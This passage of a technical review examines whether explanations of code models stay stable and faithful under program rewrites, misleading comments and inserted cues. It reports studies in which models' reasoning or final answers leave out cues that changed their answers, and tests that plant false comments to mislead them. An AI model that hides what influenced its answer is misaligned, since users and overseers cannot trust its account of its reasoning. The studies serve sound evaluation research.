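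A cluster has no fixed number from one run to the next, so they first paired old and new clusters one to one in the way that gave the greatest total overlap. The Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI) is one minus the average Jaccard index of the $K$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{CSI}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{|c_i\cap c'_{\pi(i)}|}{|c_i\cup c'_{\pi(i)}|}$$

Here $c_i$ is an old cluster and $c'_{\pi(i)}$ its new partner. Zero means that the clusters are identical. These are the results for the 11 edits:

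| Edit | CSI |
|---|---|
| Replacing identifiers with standard ones | 0.000 |
| Negating Boolean expressions | 0.232 |
| Introducing pointers | 0.266 |
| Turning `switch` statements into `if` statements | 0.301 |
| Changing the scope of variables | 0.321 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.325 |
| Changing upper and lower case (two versions) | 0.328 and 0.334 |
| Adding statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
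| Adding monitoring code | 0.440 |
| Randomising the order of statements | 0.469 |

A CSI of 0.325 means that two paired clusters of the same size share about 81% of their tokens. The figure is about 69% for reordered statements. Adding or moving statements disturbed the clusters more than renaming did. But random reordering can change what a program does, so the reordering result may partly reflect a change in meaning.

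The researchers report an average CSI of 0.288 across 14 rows and conclude that the concepts are robust. Three of those rows are for fine-tuned models rather than edits, and two of the three have a CSI of exactly zero, which lowers the average. The average for the 11 edits alone is 0.312. Excluding the edit for standard identifiers, whose CSI of zero suggests that it left the clustered data unchanged, raises the average to 0.343.

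Whether 0.3 is low depends on how much the clusters vary without any edit. The clustering method, k-means, can give different results from different starting points, and the paper does not compare two clusterings of the same unedited code. The result for Boolean expressions suggests that the variation without edits is no higher than about 0.23, but it could be close to that.

The researchers contrast their clusters with token attributions, which they say "often fluctuate under such edits". They calculated integrated gradients for code classification tasks but did not compare the scores before and after the 11 edits, so the paper provides no evidence that clusters are more stable than attributions.

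To explain a single prediction, the method also relies on attributions. It selects the highest-scoring tokens until they account for half of the total attribution, then assigns each to a cluster. If renaming `xs` moved the highest score from `/` to `len`, the explanation would change from a cluster of operators to one of functions, even if both clusters were stable. The researchers acknowledge that their method inherits the weaknesses of the attributions, and found attributions unstable when a model had to detect compilation errors.

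In their user study, three researchers judged whether a highlighted token explained why a model had identified the programming language of a piece of code. They said it did in 24.3% of cases and found the cluster helpful in another 37.0%. This shows that people find the clusters informative, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are stable or faithful.

### Comparisons of explainers on unchanged code

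Several researchers describe explainers for code as unstable without testing them on rewritten programs. In *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) begin by observing that existing methods often give unstable or inconsistent attributions on code. Their explainer, CoScoreX, scores tokens using similar examples and examples from the opposite class. They compare it with six established explainers on four models of the same general type as CodeBERT.

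The comparison uses two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency is based on how well the model does with only those tokens. In the toy classifier for `mean`, removing `/` and `len` lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only those two tokens leaves the probability at 0.9, so sufficiency is perfect.

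Roy and colleagues report that CoScoreX is competitive and performs consistently across models and tasks, particularly on sufficiency. Consistency here means that its scores vary little between models. Neither measure compares a program's explanation with that of a rewritten copy, so an explainer could score well on both and still highlight different tokens after a renaming.

The same confusion can arise with vulnerability detectors, which predict whether code contains a security flaw. *Interpreters for GNN Based Vulnerability Detection* found that explainers for four such detectors performed poorly on effectiveness, stability and robustness. Its stability test slightly changed the detector's weights and left the code unchanged. Explainers that perturb the input did better than the others on that test, but methods of this kind were the least stable in Robin's tests on rewritten code.

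Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) write in *Coca* that small changes to a program can easily alter explanations from LIME and SHAP, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it. They instead measured how well highlighted statements match those that a public dataset labels as relevant to a flaw. With ordinary training, the best combination of detector and explainer found 53% of the relevant statements, and only 36% of the statements it highlighted were relevant.

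An explainer may miss the lines that trigger a vulnerability because the detector itself doesn't rely on them. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten explainers on seven detectors. For one explainer-detector pair, the highlighted code preserved the detector's prediction in 74% to 92% of cases but covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the flaw. Edits unrelated to any vulnerability affected all seven detectors to some extent and could reverse their predictions. The detectors also flagged as vulnerable many programs that the researchers had repaired by hand.

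These results suggest that the detectors partly relied on irrelevant text. A faithful explainer would then highlight that text instead of the flaw. It might also give a very different explanation after a renaming, because the renaming would remove the text that the detector relied on.

### Tests of large code models

Most tests that rewrite the input to large code models measure changes in the output rather than the explanation. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) groups earlier studies by method. The studies that edited the input mostly report failures (worse generated code or changed predictions). Studies of attributions and internal representations are in separate groups.

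Output tests still help in planning a stability test. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked models to predict what short programs return, and found that the type of edit matters a great deal:

| Model | Accuracy before | After renaming variables | After unrolling loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 30.9% | 34.9% | 8.9% |
| GraniteCode | 32.6% | 35.4% | 8.1% |
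| Llama 3.2 | 26.5% | 37.5% | 6.6% |
| Mistral | 23.8% | 25.5% | 6.5% |

Stronger models make far fewer errors on such programs, but the difference between edits creates a general problem for comparing them. If a tester keeps only pairs for which the model gives the same output, loop unrolling may leave far fewer pairs than renaming does, and those pairs may come from unusually easy programs. The tester should then compare the two edits only on programs for which the model's output stayed the same after each edit.

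In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing explanations. They asked ten large language models, all released by 2025, whether a program was vulnerable and what the root cause was. The programs came from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small programs with known flaws. They rewrote 100 of these programs using 26 kinds of edit, including renaming and dead code, but left the lines that caused the flaw unchanged. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning had not changed.

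The score is F1, and a flaw counts as found only if the model also identifies the right cause. The basic prompt contained the code and its context, while the guided prompt also included the type of vulnerability to look for.

| Model | Basic prompt, before | Basic prompt, after | Guided prompt, before | Guided prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
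| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

With the basic prompt, the average score fell by half. With the guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found more of the flaws after rewriting (79%) than before (52%), although a slightly smaller share of the flaws it reported was correct. Lu and colleagues noticed that the model explicitly recognised the inserted changes, and suggest that its training may have prepared it for them.

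The researchers attribute the drops to the models' reliance on superficial features of the code, but other causes may have contributed. While preparing the rewritten set, they removed comments that marked the flaw and changed function names that gave it away. If the original programs still contained these hints, part of the drop comes from losing them. The two sets also may not match exactly, because the percentages of flaws found fit 50 vulnerable programs before rewriting and 52 after.

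The score also mixes changed verdicts with changed explanations. A model that correctly explained a flaw before the rewrite and then called the program safe loses as much as one that kept its verdict but named the wrong cause. A model that gave the same wrong cause both times loses nothing, and its explanation was perfectly stable. To measure stability, a tester would have to compare the two explanations with each other, rather than with the correct answer, and only where the verdict stayed the same.

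## What changed comments do to token attributions and to written reasoning

Some of the programs in Lu and colleagues' test may have contained comments that revealed the flaw. Comments don't affect what a program does, but a code model can use them to infer what the programmer intended.

Comments are also easier to remove than code, because deleting a whole comment leaves an ordinary function of a kind common in code models' training data. If the output changes after the deletion, an unusual input is therefore less likely to be the cause.

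### When a comment should matter

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether `mean` crashes on an empty list. The answer depends only on the code, so a sound classifier would ignore the comment. Other defects depend on what the programmer intended. If the comment read "return the median of the list", the function would be wrong even though it runs, and the comment would be the only evidence of the error.

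A model that summarises code has more reason to use comments, because an accurate comment is already a summary. It can still make mistakes by copying an outdated comment. If testers grade the summary against the original comment, leaving that comment in the input gives the model the answer.

| Task | New comment | What a sound model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a crash on an empty list | "compute the mean of the values" | give the same answer and ignore the comment |
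| Detect a crash on an empty list | "return the median of the list" | give the same answer and ignore the comment |
| Detect code that doesn't match its purpose | "return the median of the list" | report a defect, relying on "median" |
| Summarise the function | "compute the mean of the values" | write an equivalent summary, perhaps relying on different words |
| Summarise the function | "return the median of the list" | still describe an average, relying more on the code |

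The table describes how the model should behave. If the model relies on a comment it should ignore, a faithful explanation will highlight that comment.

### CodeQ and the effect of a docstring

CodeQ, the method that Khati and colleagues developed, compares explanations for prompts with and without a docstring. A docstring is a piece of text at the start of a Python function that describes it, much as a comment would. They built four sets of 100 prompts from a collection of 50,000 Python snippets. The sets contained:

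- the function's signature (its name and parameters) and part of its body
- the docstring, signature and body
- the docstring and signature
- the docstring alone

The model, codeparrot-small (110 million parameters), continued each prompt 30 times and produced 12,000 pieces of code. CodeQ used greedy rationalization to find a rationale for each generated token, then replaced the tokens with categories, such as loops or punctuation for code and nouns or verbs for natural language. Finally, it combined the results into a table of how strongly tokens in one category support the prediction of tokens in another.

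These are some of the average strengths:

| Influence | Signature and body | Docstring, signature and body | Docstring and signature | Docstring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions on punctuation | 0.647 | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.196 |
| Assertions on assertions | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| Assertions on exceptions | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.490 |
| Functional constructs on assertions | 0.000 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
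| Nouns on object-oriented constructs | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.185 |
| Nouns on `return` | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| Punctuation on punctuation | 0.131 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.121 |

Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on familiar code patterns when the prompt is mostly code, and makes more use of meaning when the prompt includes a description. They cite how functional constructs influence assertions in the second set and how assertions influence exceptions in the fourth.

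However, the largest changes involve rare categories. In the set without docstrings, exception tokens appeared in rationales an average of 43 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 52, while nouns appeared about 68,200 times. A few unusual programs could therefore account for the 0.647 figure. The influence of functional constructs on assertions is zero in three of the four sets, which suggests that it also depends on a few cases. The strength of influence between common categories, such as punctuation and nouns, changed much less.

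Adding a docstring also did not make nouns more influential overall. Averaged over the eight code categories in the published table, their influence was 0.095 without a docstring and 0.088 with one. It reached 0.115 only when the docstring was the whole prompt. Nouns are also a poor stand-in for the docstring, because even when the prompts had no docstring, nouns appeared in rationales almost as often as identifiers.

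The comparison also changes more than the docstring. Khati and colleagues do not say whether the four sets use the same functions. Even if the functions are the same, the model writes different code for different prompts, so the explanations account for different outputs. A direct test would keep the generated code fixed, remove the docstring from each prompt, and compare the scores of the remaining tokens.

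### What CodeQ's counts can show

Khati and colleagues also counted how often each category appeared in rationales and concluded that the model favours shallow syntax over program logic. In the set without docstrings, comments made up about 0.6% of the rationale tokens and conditionals about 0.05%. But they didn't adjust these counts for how often each category occurs in the input. A typical function has many more punctuation marks than `if` statements, so punctuation would appear more often in rationales even if the search picked tokens at random.

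The counts are also inconsistent. In the text, structural tokens are the most common category, with about 1.19 million occurrences. In the table for the first prompt set, they occur 69,100 times, and the most common category is "errors", with 180,000.

CodeQ also works on models that generate tests. On 1,000 Java examples, BART-large relied most on the method under test, which had an average influence of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for method signatures and 0.14 for the class.

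In a separate study, 37 researchers and students marked the tokens they thought were responsible for a model's output. Their choices overlapped little with the rationales (Jaccard index of 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation). This comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Eight of the ten outputs were also wrong, so participants mostly had to guess why the model had made a mistake.

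### The argument from entropy

To show that the categories capture real patterns, Khati and colleagues measured Shannon entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of rationale tokens that belong to type $i$. Entropy was 18.2 to 20.9 bits for individual tokens and about half that, 9.7 to 10.0 bits, for categories. They treat this drop as evidence that the categories separate a meaningful signal from noise.

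Pooling can never raise entropy, however, whether or not the groups make sense. If `/`, `len`, `sum` and `xs` each make up a quarter of the tokens, the entropy is 2 bits. Sorting them into any two pairs lowers it to 1 bit. In general, for a rule $g$ that assigns each token $X$ to a group,

$$H(X)=H\big(g(X)\big)+H\big(X\mid g(X)\big)\ \ge\ H\big(g(X)\big)$$

The last term on the left-hand equality is the detail that pooling discards, and it can't be negative.

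The reported entropies are also too high for the 30 categories listed in the paper. Entropy is greatest when all categories are equally common, which gives a maximum of $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. If Khati and colleagues counted pairs of categories instead, there would be 900 combinations and a maximum of 9.81 bits, which three of their four results still exceed. The average counts in their table for the first prompt set give about 3.0 bits, but they report 9.74. They must have calculated entropy over some other set of outcomes.

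Randomly assigning tokens to 30 groups would leave at most 4.9 bits, a fall of at least 73% from the 18.18 bits reported for the first prompt set. The reported fall was 46%. A fairer test would check whether tokens in the same syntax category support similar outputs more often than tokens in random groups of the same size.

Khati and colleagues also report that pooling raised the median rationale probability about sixfold, from below 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most categories. Grouping alone can't explain this increase, because all but one very rare category had a median of at least 0.025. About half of all the tokens in those categories must therefore score at least 0.025, which is inconsistent with a token median below 0.012. The two medians must describe different sets of numbers, so the increase is weak evidence of a stronger signal.

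### Removing comments in `do_code`

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, measured how inline comments affect a model's predictions. Their method, `do_code`, tries to separate the effect of a change from other differences between programs, such as length. It estimates the average treatment effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=E[Y\mid do(T=1)]-E[Y\mid do(T=0)]$$

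$T$ indicates which version of the code the model receives, with or without comments, and $Y$ measures how well the model predicts the code. The notation $do$ means that someone sets $T$ deliberately. The comparison used 6,664 Java methods and three models that Palacio and colleagues trained themselves.

The estimated effects on overall prediction error were tiny, from 0.00003 to 0.0026, and unreliable. Adding a random, irrelevant variable to the analysis should leave the estimate unchanged, but it cut the estimate for one model from 0.0023 to 0.0011 and reversed the sign for another. Palacio and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion about comments, and the result doesn't show that comments have no effect.

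They report strong correlations between removing comments and the prediction of certain tokens, including 0.998 for operators in a GPT-2 model. But they calculate this correlation as one minus the distance between the predictions with and without comments, which their table gives as 0.002 on a scale where zero means identical. The predictions for operators were therefore almost the same with and without comments, which contradicts the reported correlation.

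Palacio and colleagues found larger effects for pairs of methods that do the same thing but differ in names, literal values, types, layout or comments. Since these differences occur together, the result can't isolate the effect of comments. For the same models, one estimation method gave effects between 0.56 and 0.87, and another gave effects below 0.002.

These comparisons concern predictions, so they don't show how attributions change when a comment changes. None of the papers discussed here compares token attributions before and after back-translating code comments.

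### Misleading comments and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike token scores, this text can describe how the model used a comment. But the model generates it the same way as any other output, and the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false text in a program misleads models. It used 1,279 questions about short Python programs, and most of the questions ask what a program returns. The correct answer depends only on the code, so a false comment should not influence the model's answer.

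*CodeCrash* reports an average performance drop of 23.2% across 17 models on questions about a program's output. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the drop was still 13.8%. Models trained specifically to reason did better, but plausible false hints could make them generate two to three times as many tokens. In extreme cases, QwQ-32B's reasoning broke down completely, which Lam and colleagues call "Reasoning Collapse".

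An earlier version of the paper describes how Lam and colleagues made the edits. They first removed all existing comments. GPT-4o then wrote generic comments that contradicted the code, and the researchers filtered them by hand. In other copies, they put similar false statements in `print` calls or added a specific but wrong hint about the program's behaviour. These are the average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered without reasoning first:

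| Edit | CRUXEVAL (synthetic programs) | LiveCodeBench (human-written programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing names with placeholders | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| False descriptive comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False `print` messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Wrong hint in a comment | 7.1 | 17.8 |

False comments and false `print` messages did about equal harm, so text could mislead models even when it wasn't marked as a comment. The most harmful kind of text differed between models. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 points with false descriptive comments and 12.9 with wrong hints, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.1 and 32.1. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may overstate how easily current models are misled. The drops are measured against code without comments, so they combine the effect of adding text with the effect of that text being false.

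*CodeCrash* measures accuracy and reasoning length, neither of which shows whether the reasoning is faithful. Suppose someone adds the false comment "returns 0 for an empty list" to `mean`, and this misleads a model into answering that `mean([])` returns 0. The model's reasoning would be faithful if it cited the comment and unfaithful if it invented a reason based on the code, but accuracy counts both cases as the same error. Length is also ambiguous, because a model may write more when it openly compares the comment with the code or when it repeats itself without progress.

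### Checking whether the reasoning mentions a cue

Researchers have tested faithfulness more directly by inserting a cue that changes a model's answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a false answer key in the question's metadata.

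Young counted a cue as influential only if the model switched to the answer that it suggested. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs with a cue. The proportion of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue was then the faithfulness rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{influenced answers}}$$

According to one judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, the overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second procedure searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. It gave 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases. The difference between the two was much larger for some cues:

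| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The models' order also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first under the keyword procedure and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A likely reason is that the keyword search accepts any mention of the cue, whereas the judges had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor but invents another justification could therefore be counted by the keyword search and rejected by the judges.

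The distinction would matter even more for code, because a model that explains `mean` will probably use the word "average" whether or not it relied on the comment. A keyword search could count this as acknowledging the comment, so a test should insert a specific false statement that the code wouldn't suggest.

The result also depends on which text the researcher examines. In a rougher keyword count, mentions of the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A user who sees only the final answer would get a very different impression of how openly the model reports its influences.

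Young ran each question without a cue only once. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this, and a changed answer could match the cue by chance. Repeating the unaltered questions would show how often this happens, just as repeated runs of LIME show its noise floor.

### Measuring how strong an edit is

If a model's answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have ignored the changed text, or the edit may have been too weak to matter. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate edits by how much they should affect the answer:

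| Strength | Expected effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, as with a paraphrase or an irrelevant change |
| 1 | a small shift that leaves support for the answer in place |
| 2 | support for the answer weakens or disappears |
| 3 | support clearly moves to another available answer |

An edit's strength rating depends on the task. Changing "average" to "median" in the comment in `mean` is rated 0 if the question is whether the function crashes on an empty list. It is rated 3 if the question is whether the function does what the comment describes, because the edit changes the correct answer from yes to no.

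Le and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate edits to 96 multiple-choice questions and to the written reasoning for them. Its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.89, while the correlation for cosine distance, a common automatic measure of change in meaning, was close to zero. Gemini had an advantage because it also received the question and the rating criteria, but the result shows why similarity between two comments is a poor guide to whether an explanation should change.

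They then rated an existing collection of edits in which another model had added a mistake to one step of the reasoning. More than half had a strength of 0 or 1, and for most of the models tested, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. Keeping the same answer after one of these edits is therefore often reasonable, and may reflect a weak test rather than unfaithful reasoning.

To take strength into account, Le and colleagues calculate how often answers change, or flip, at each level:

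$$\mathrm{FR}(s)=\frac{\text{number of edits of strength } s \text{ that change the answer}}{\text{number of edits of strength } s}$$

A consistent model should have a high flip rate at strength 3 and a low one at strength 0. When the question was edited, the flip rate often exceeded 20% even for harmless rewording (strength 0). Edits to the reasoning rarely had this effect. Some of the flips may come from edits that the judge rated too low, since its ratings did not perfectly match the annotator's.

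The two kinds of edit can also rank models differently. On questions about sport, the smallest Llama model had the largest gap of the four models between its flip rates at strengths 3 and 0 when the reasoning was edited (96.0 percentage points), but the smallest gap when the question was edited (12.6 points). Le and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only on the same kind of edit. They also stress that their method measures self-consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness, because a model can give a consistent explanation and still reach its answer in another way.

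### Training models to predict what a deletion would do

A model's account of its own reasoning would be easier to check if it made a prediction, such as "without the comment, I would have answered differently". A tester could then delete the comment and see. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to make predictions of this kind. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target model's answer with and without it:

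$$T(\mathcal M,x,\tilde x)=d\big(\mathcal M(x),\,\mathcal M(x\setminus\tilde x)\big)$$

$\mathcal M$ is the target model, $x$ is the complete input, $\tilde x$ is the part removed, and $d$ is the difference between the answers with and without $\tilde x$. A second model then learned to predict from the complete input whether removing $\tilde x$ would change the answer and what the new answer would be. The target model, Qwen3-8B, changed its answer in about half of the examples.

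| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct | New answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. This matches the finding that models often fail to mention hints that affected them, and suggests that asking a model whether a comment mattered is unreliable. After training, it predicted its own behaviour much better than the Llama model did. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning a model has information about its own workings that other models lack.

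The result also fits a simpler explanation. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B contains roughly the same facts as the original and is likely to be uncertain about the same questions. It could therefore predict how the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, using no information about how the hint affected the original. The prediction would be useful to a tester either way, but it would explain the model's reasoning only if it drew on that information.

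The researchers use one network to explain another, as in greedy rationalization after fine-tuning, but here they check the predictions against the original model's answers. They used short hints in a fixed format, so the predictions may be less accurate for code comments, which vary in wording and often repeat information in the code.

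## Telling a change in the model's reasoning from an artefact

An explanation may change after a tester rewords a comment, even if the output stays the same and the tester has matched the old tokens to the new ones. Either the model now relies on different tokens, or the edit, the explainer or the measure produced the difference.

### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

When a rewrite changes the explanation but not the model's output, many researchers treat the change as a fault in the explainer, because they assume that similar inputs with the same output should get similar explanations. Sinha and colleagues relied on this assumption when they concluded from the ExplainFooler attacks that integrated gradients and LIME are fragile. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) explicitly adopts it as an axiom.

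Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that the model may have reached the same output through different reasoning, in which case a changed explanation is correct. A long calculation ends in one of only a few labels, so different calculations can produce the same label. With two classes, even a model that chose at random would give the original and rewritten code the same label half the time. Tiny edits can also change a model's calculation enough to reverse its label, so other tiny edits could plausibly change the calculation without changing the label.

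To test this, Ju and colleagues built a classifier whose reasoning they could observe without an explainer. Its first part selects about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and its second part predicts the label from those words alone. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible but kept the label, counting each synonym as the same word as the original. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a rewritten version that shared no selected words with the original. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

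The experiment makes it hard to argue that equal labels imply equal reasoning, but it has limits. The first part of the classifier reads the whole sentence, so it could determine the label itself and then pass on any word that fits that label. The selection would then change even though the basis for the decision had not. The edits also came from a search, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. Finally, the selections are small, and two random selections of four words from a 20-word sentence have no words in common 38% of the time.

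The two sides make different assumptions about the model. The first assumes that it responds smoothly to edits that people consider harmless. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved that if a model's output can change only slowly as the input changes, so can the attributions from explainers that remove parts of the input. The second assumes only that models can be inconsistent. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the explainer is right, because a changed explanation could be correct or could be noise.

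Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist adversarial edits, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps make it more likely that the reasoning stayed the same. But they also limit the conclusions to sturdier models and easier inputs, so they are little help to someone who has to explain a particular code model. That person has to examine the possible causes of an artefact separately.

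### Two routes from an edit to an explanation

Amara and colleagues call an edit's effect on an explanation indirect when it comes through a change in the model's prediction, and direct when it comes from a change in the number or order of tokens. They regard separating the two as a major challenge and suggest drawing a causal graph. A stability test must also count effects through the model's internal calculation as indirect, because the calculation can change while the prediction stays the same.

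Adding the dead branch `if False: print(xs)` to `mean` lengthens the function from 23 tokens to 30. By the formula that Khati and colleagues give, KernelSHAP then uses 2,108 model runs instead of 2,094, so it has to estimate seven more scores from almost the same number of runs. The new scores may be noisier even if the classifier ignores the branch.

Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because its baseline gets longer too. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.10 for a blank input of 23 tokens and 0.25 for a blank input of 30. If it outputs 0.9 for both versions of the function, the total score still falls from 0.80 to 0.65, because completeness requires the scores to sum to the real output minus the baseline output. Recording the baseline output for both versions reveals this and takes two extra model runs.

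Replacing text with the same number of tokens avoids both effects. A tester who has to insert text can compare the result with a second insertion of the same length at the same place. The two edited versions have the same token count and positions, so any difference between their explanations must have another cause.

### Randomness in the explainer

Measuring the noise floor of LIME or KernelSHAP requires several runs on each version, because the rewritten input may be noisier than the original. If $\phi_r(x)$ is the explanation from run $r$ and $d$ is a distance between explanations, the change beyond the noise floor is

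$$E=\overline{d\big(\phi_r(x),\phi_s(\tilde x)\big)}-\tfrac12\Big[\overline{d\big(\phi_r(x),\phi_s(x)\big)}+\overline{d\big(\phi_r(\tilde x),\phi_s(\tilde x)\big)}\Big]$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs of different runs. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 between the two versions, 0.12 between runs on the original and 0.18 between runs on the rewritten copy. The noise floor is the average of the last two, 0.15, so the change beyond it, $E$, is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. If $d$ is the squared straight-line distance, $E$ estimates exactly the squared distance between the two average explanations. For other measures, $E$ is a rougher guide.

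Gan and colleagues offer a test for individual scores, called MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution). It adds small random changes to the input, explains each altered copy, and counts how many of the $N$ scores for a token exceed a threshold $h$. If the true median were exactly $h$, each score would have an even chance of exceeding it. The probability of seeing $k$ or more scores above $h$ would then be

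$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,0.5^{N}$$

With MeTFA's default of ten copies, nine scores above the threshold give $p=0.011$ and eight give $p=0.055$, so the token needs at least nine to count as important at the usual 5% level. The test works with so few copies because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and one extreme score can't distort it. The same reasoning gives a 97.9% confidence interval for the median, which runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest of the ten scores.

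MeTFA also produces a smoothed explanation by averaging only the scores inside the interval. On photographs, this roughly halved the variation in the scores from RISE, an explainer that samples random masks. But using altered copies again relies on the disputed axiom. If a small change to the input really alters what the model relies on, averaging over the copies conceals that difference.

A tester can use the same statistics without assuming the axiom by rerunning the explainer on unaltered inputs. Suppose LIME explains the original and the rewritten `mean` ten times each, and the tester pairs the runs at random. If the score of `/` is lower after the edit in all ten pairs, the two-sided probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is 0.002. If it is lower in nine of the ten pairs, the probability is 0.021. Testing all 23 tokens needs a stricter threshold, or a few are likely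 to pass by chance.

The order of the tokens needs a separate check, since two scores can be too close for a noisy explainer to rank. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. They then measure how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ are apart:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min\big(p(t),q(t)\big)\,dt}{\int\max\big(p(t),q(t)\big)\,dt}$$

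The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is the Jaccard index turned into a distance and applied to curves instead of sets. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose pairwise distances are all at least a chosen threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. For example, if `/` has an average score of 0.5 and `len` has 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.98, and the order is reliable. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a distance of only 0.81, and a swap between the two tokens after an edit would mean little.

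Conti and colleagues tested the measure on four tabular datasets, such as medical records, not on text or code. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. The estimates changed little with fewer runs, although five runs made the features of one dataset look better separated than they were. Conti and colleagues compared different features of one input, but the same distance could compare one token's scores before and after an edit.

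Repeated runs can rule out sampling noise as the cause of a change, but they can't detect a consistent mistake, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge.

### Unfamiliar inputs inside the explainer

For explainers that remove tokens, Lin and colleagues write the attribution as

$$\phi=A\,v$$

where $v$ lists the model's output for every subset of the input and $A$ is a fixed table of weights. This makes the source of a change clear. If exact Shapley values differ after an edit and the old tokens keep their places, the model's output must have changed for at least one subset. That subset may be a fragment no programmer would ever write.

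A model's behaviour on realistic programs puts almost no limit on its behaviour on such fragments. Lin and colleagues show this by comparing two models, $f$ and $f'$, that receive the same partial input $x_S$, with the missing parts filled in:

$$|f(x_S)-f'(x_S)|\le \varepsilon\,Q+2B\,(1-Q)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, $Q$ is the share of filled-in inputs that are realistic, and $B$ is the largest possible output. If two classifiers never differ by more than 0.01 on real programs, but half of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic, then with $B=1$ the limit is 1.005. This exceeds any possible difference between two probabilities, so the classifiers could receive completely different explanations despite giving nearly the same outputs on real programs.

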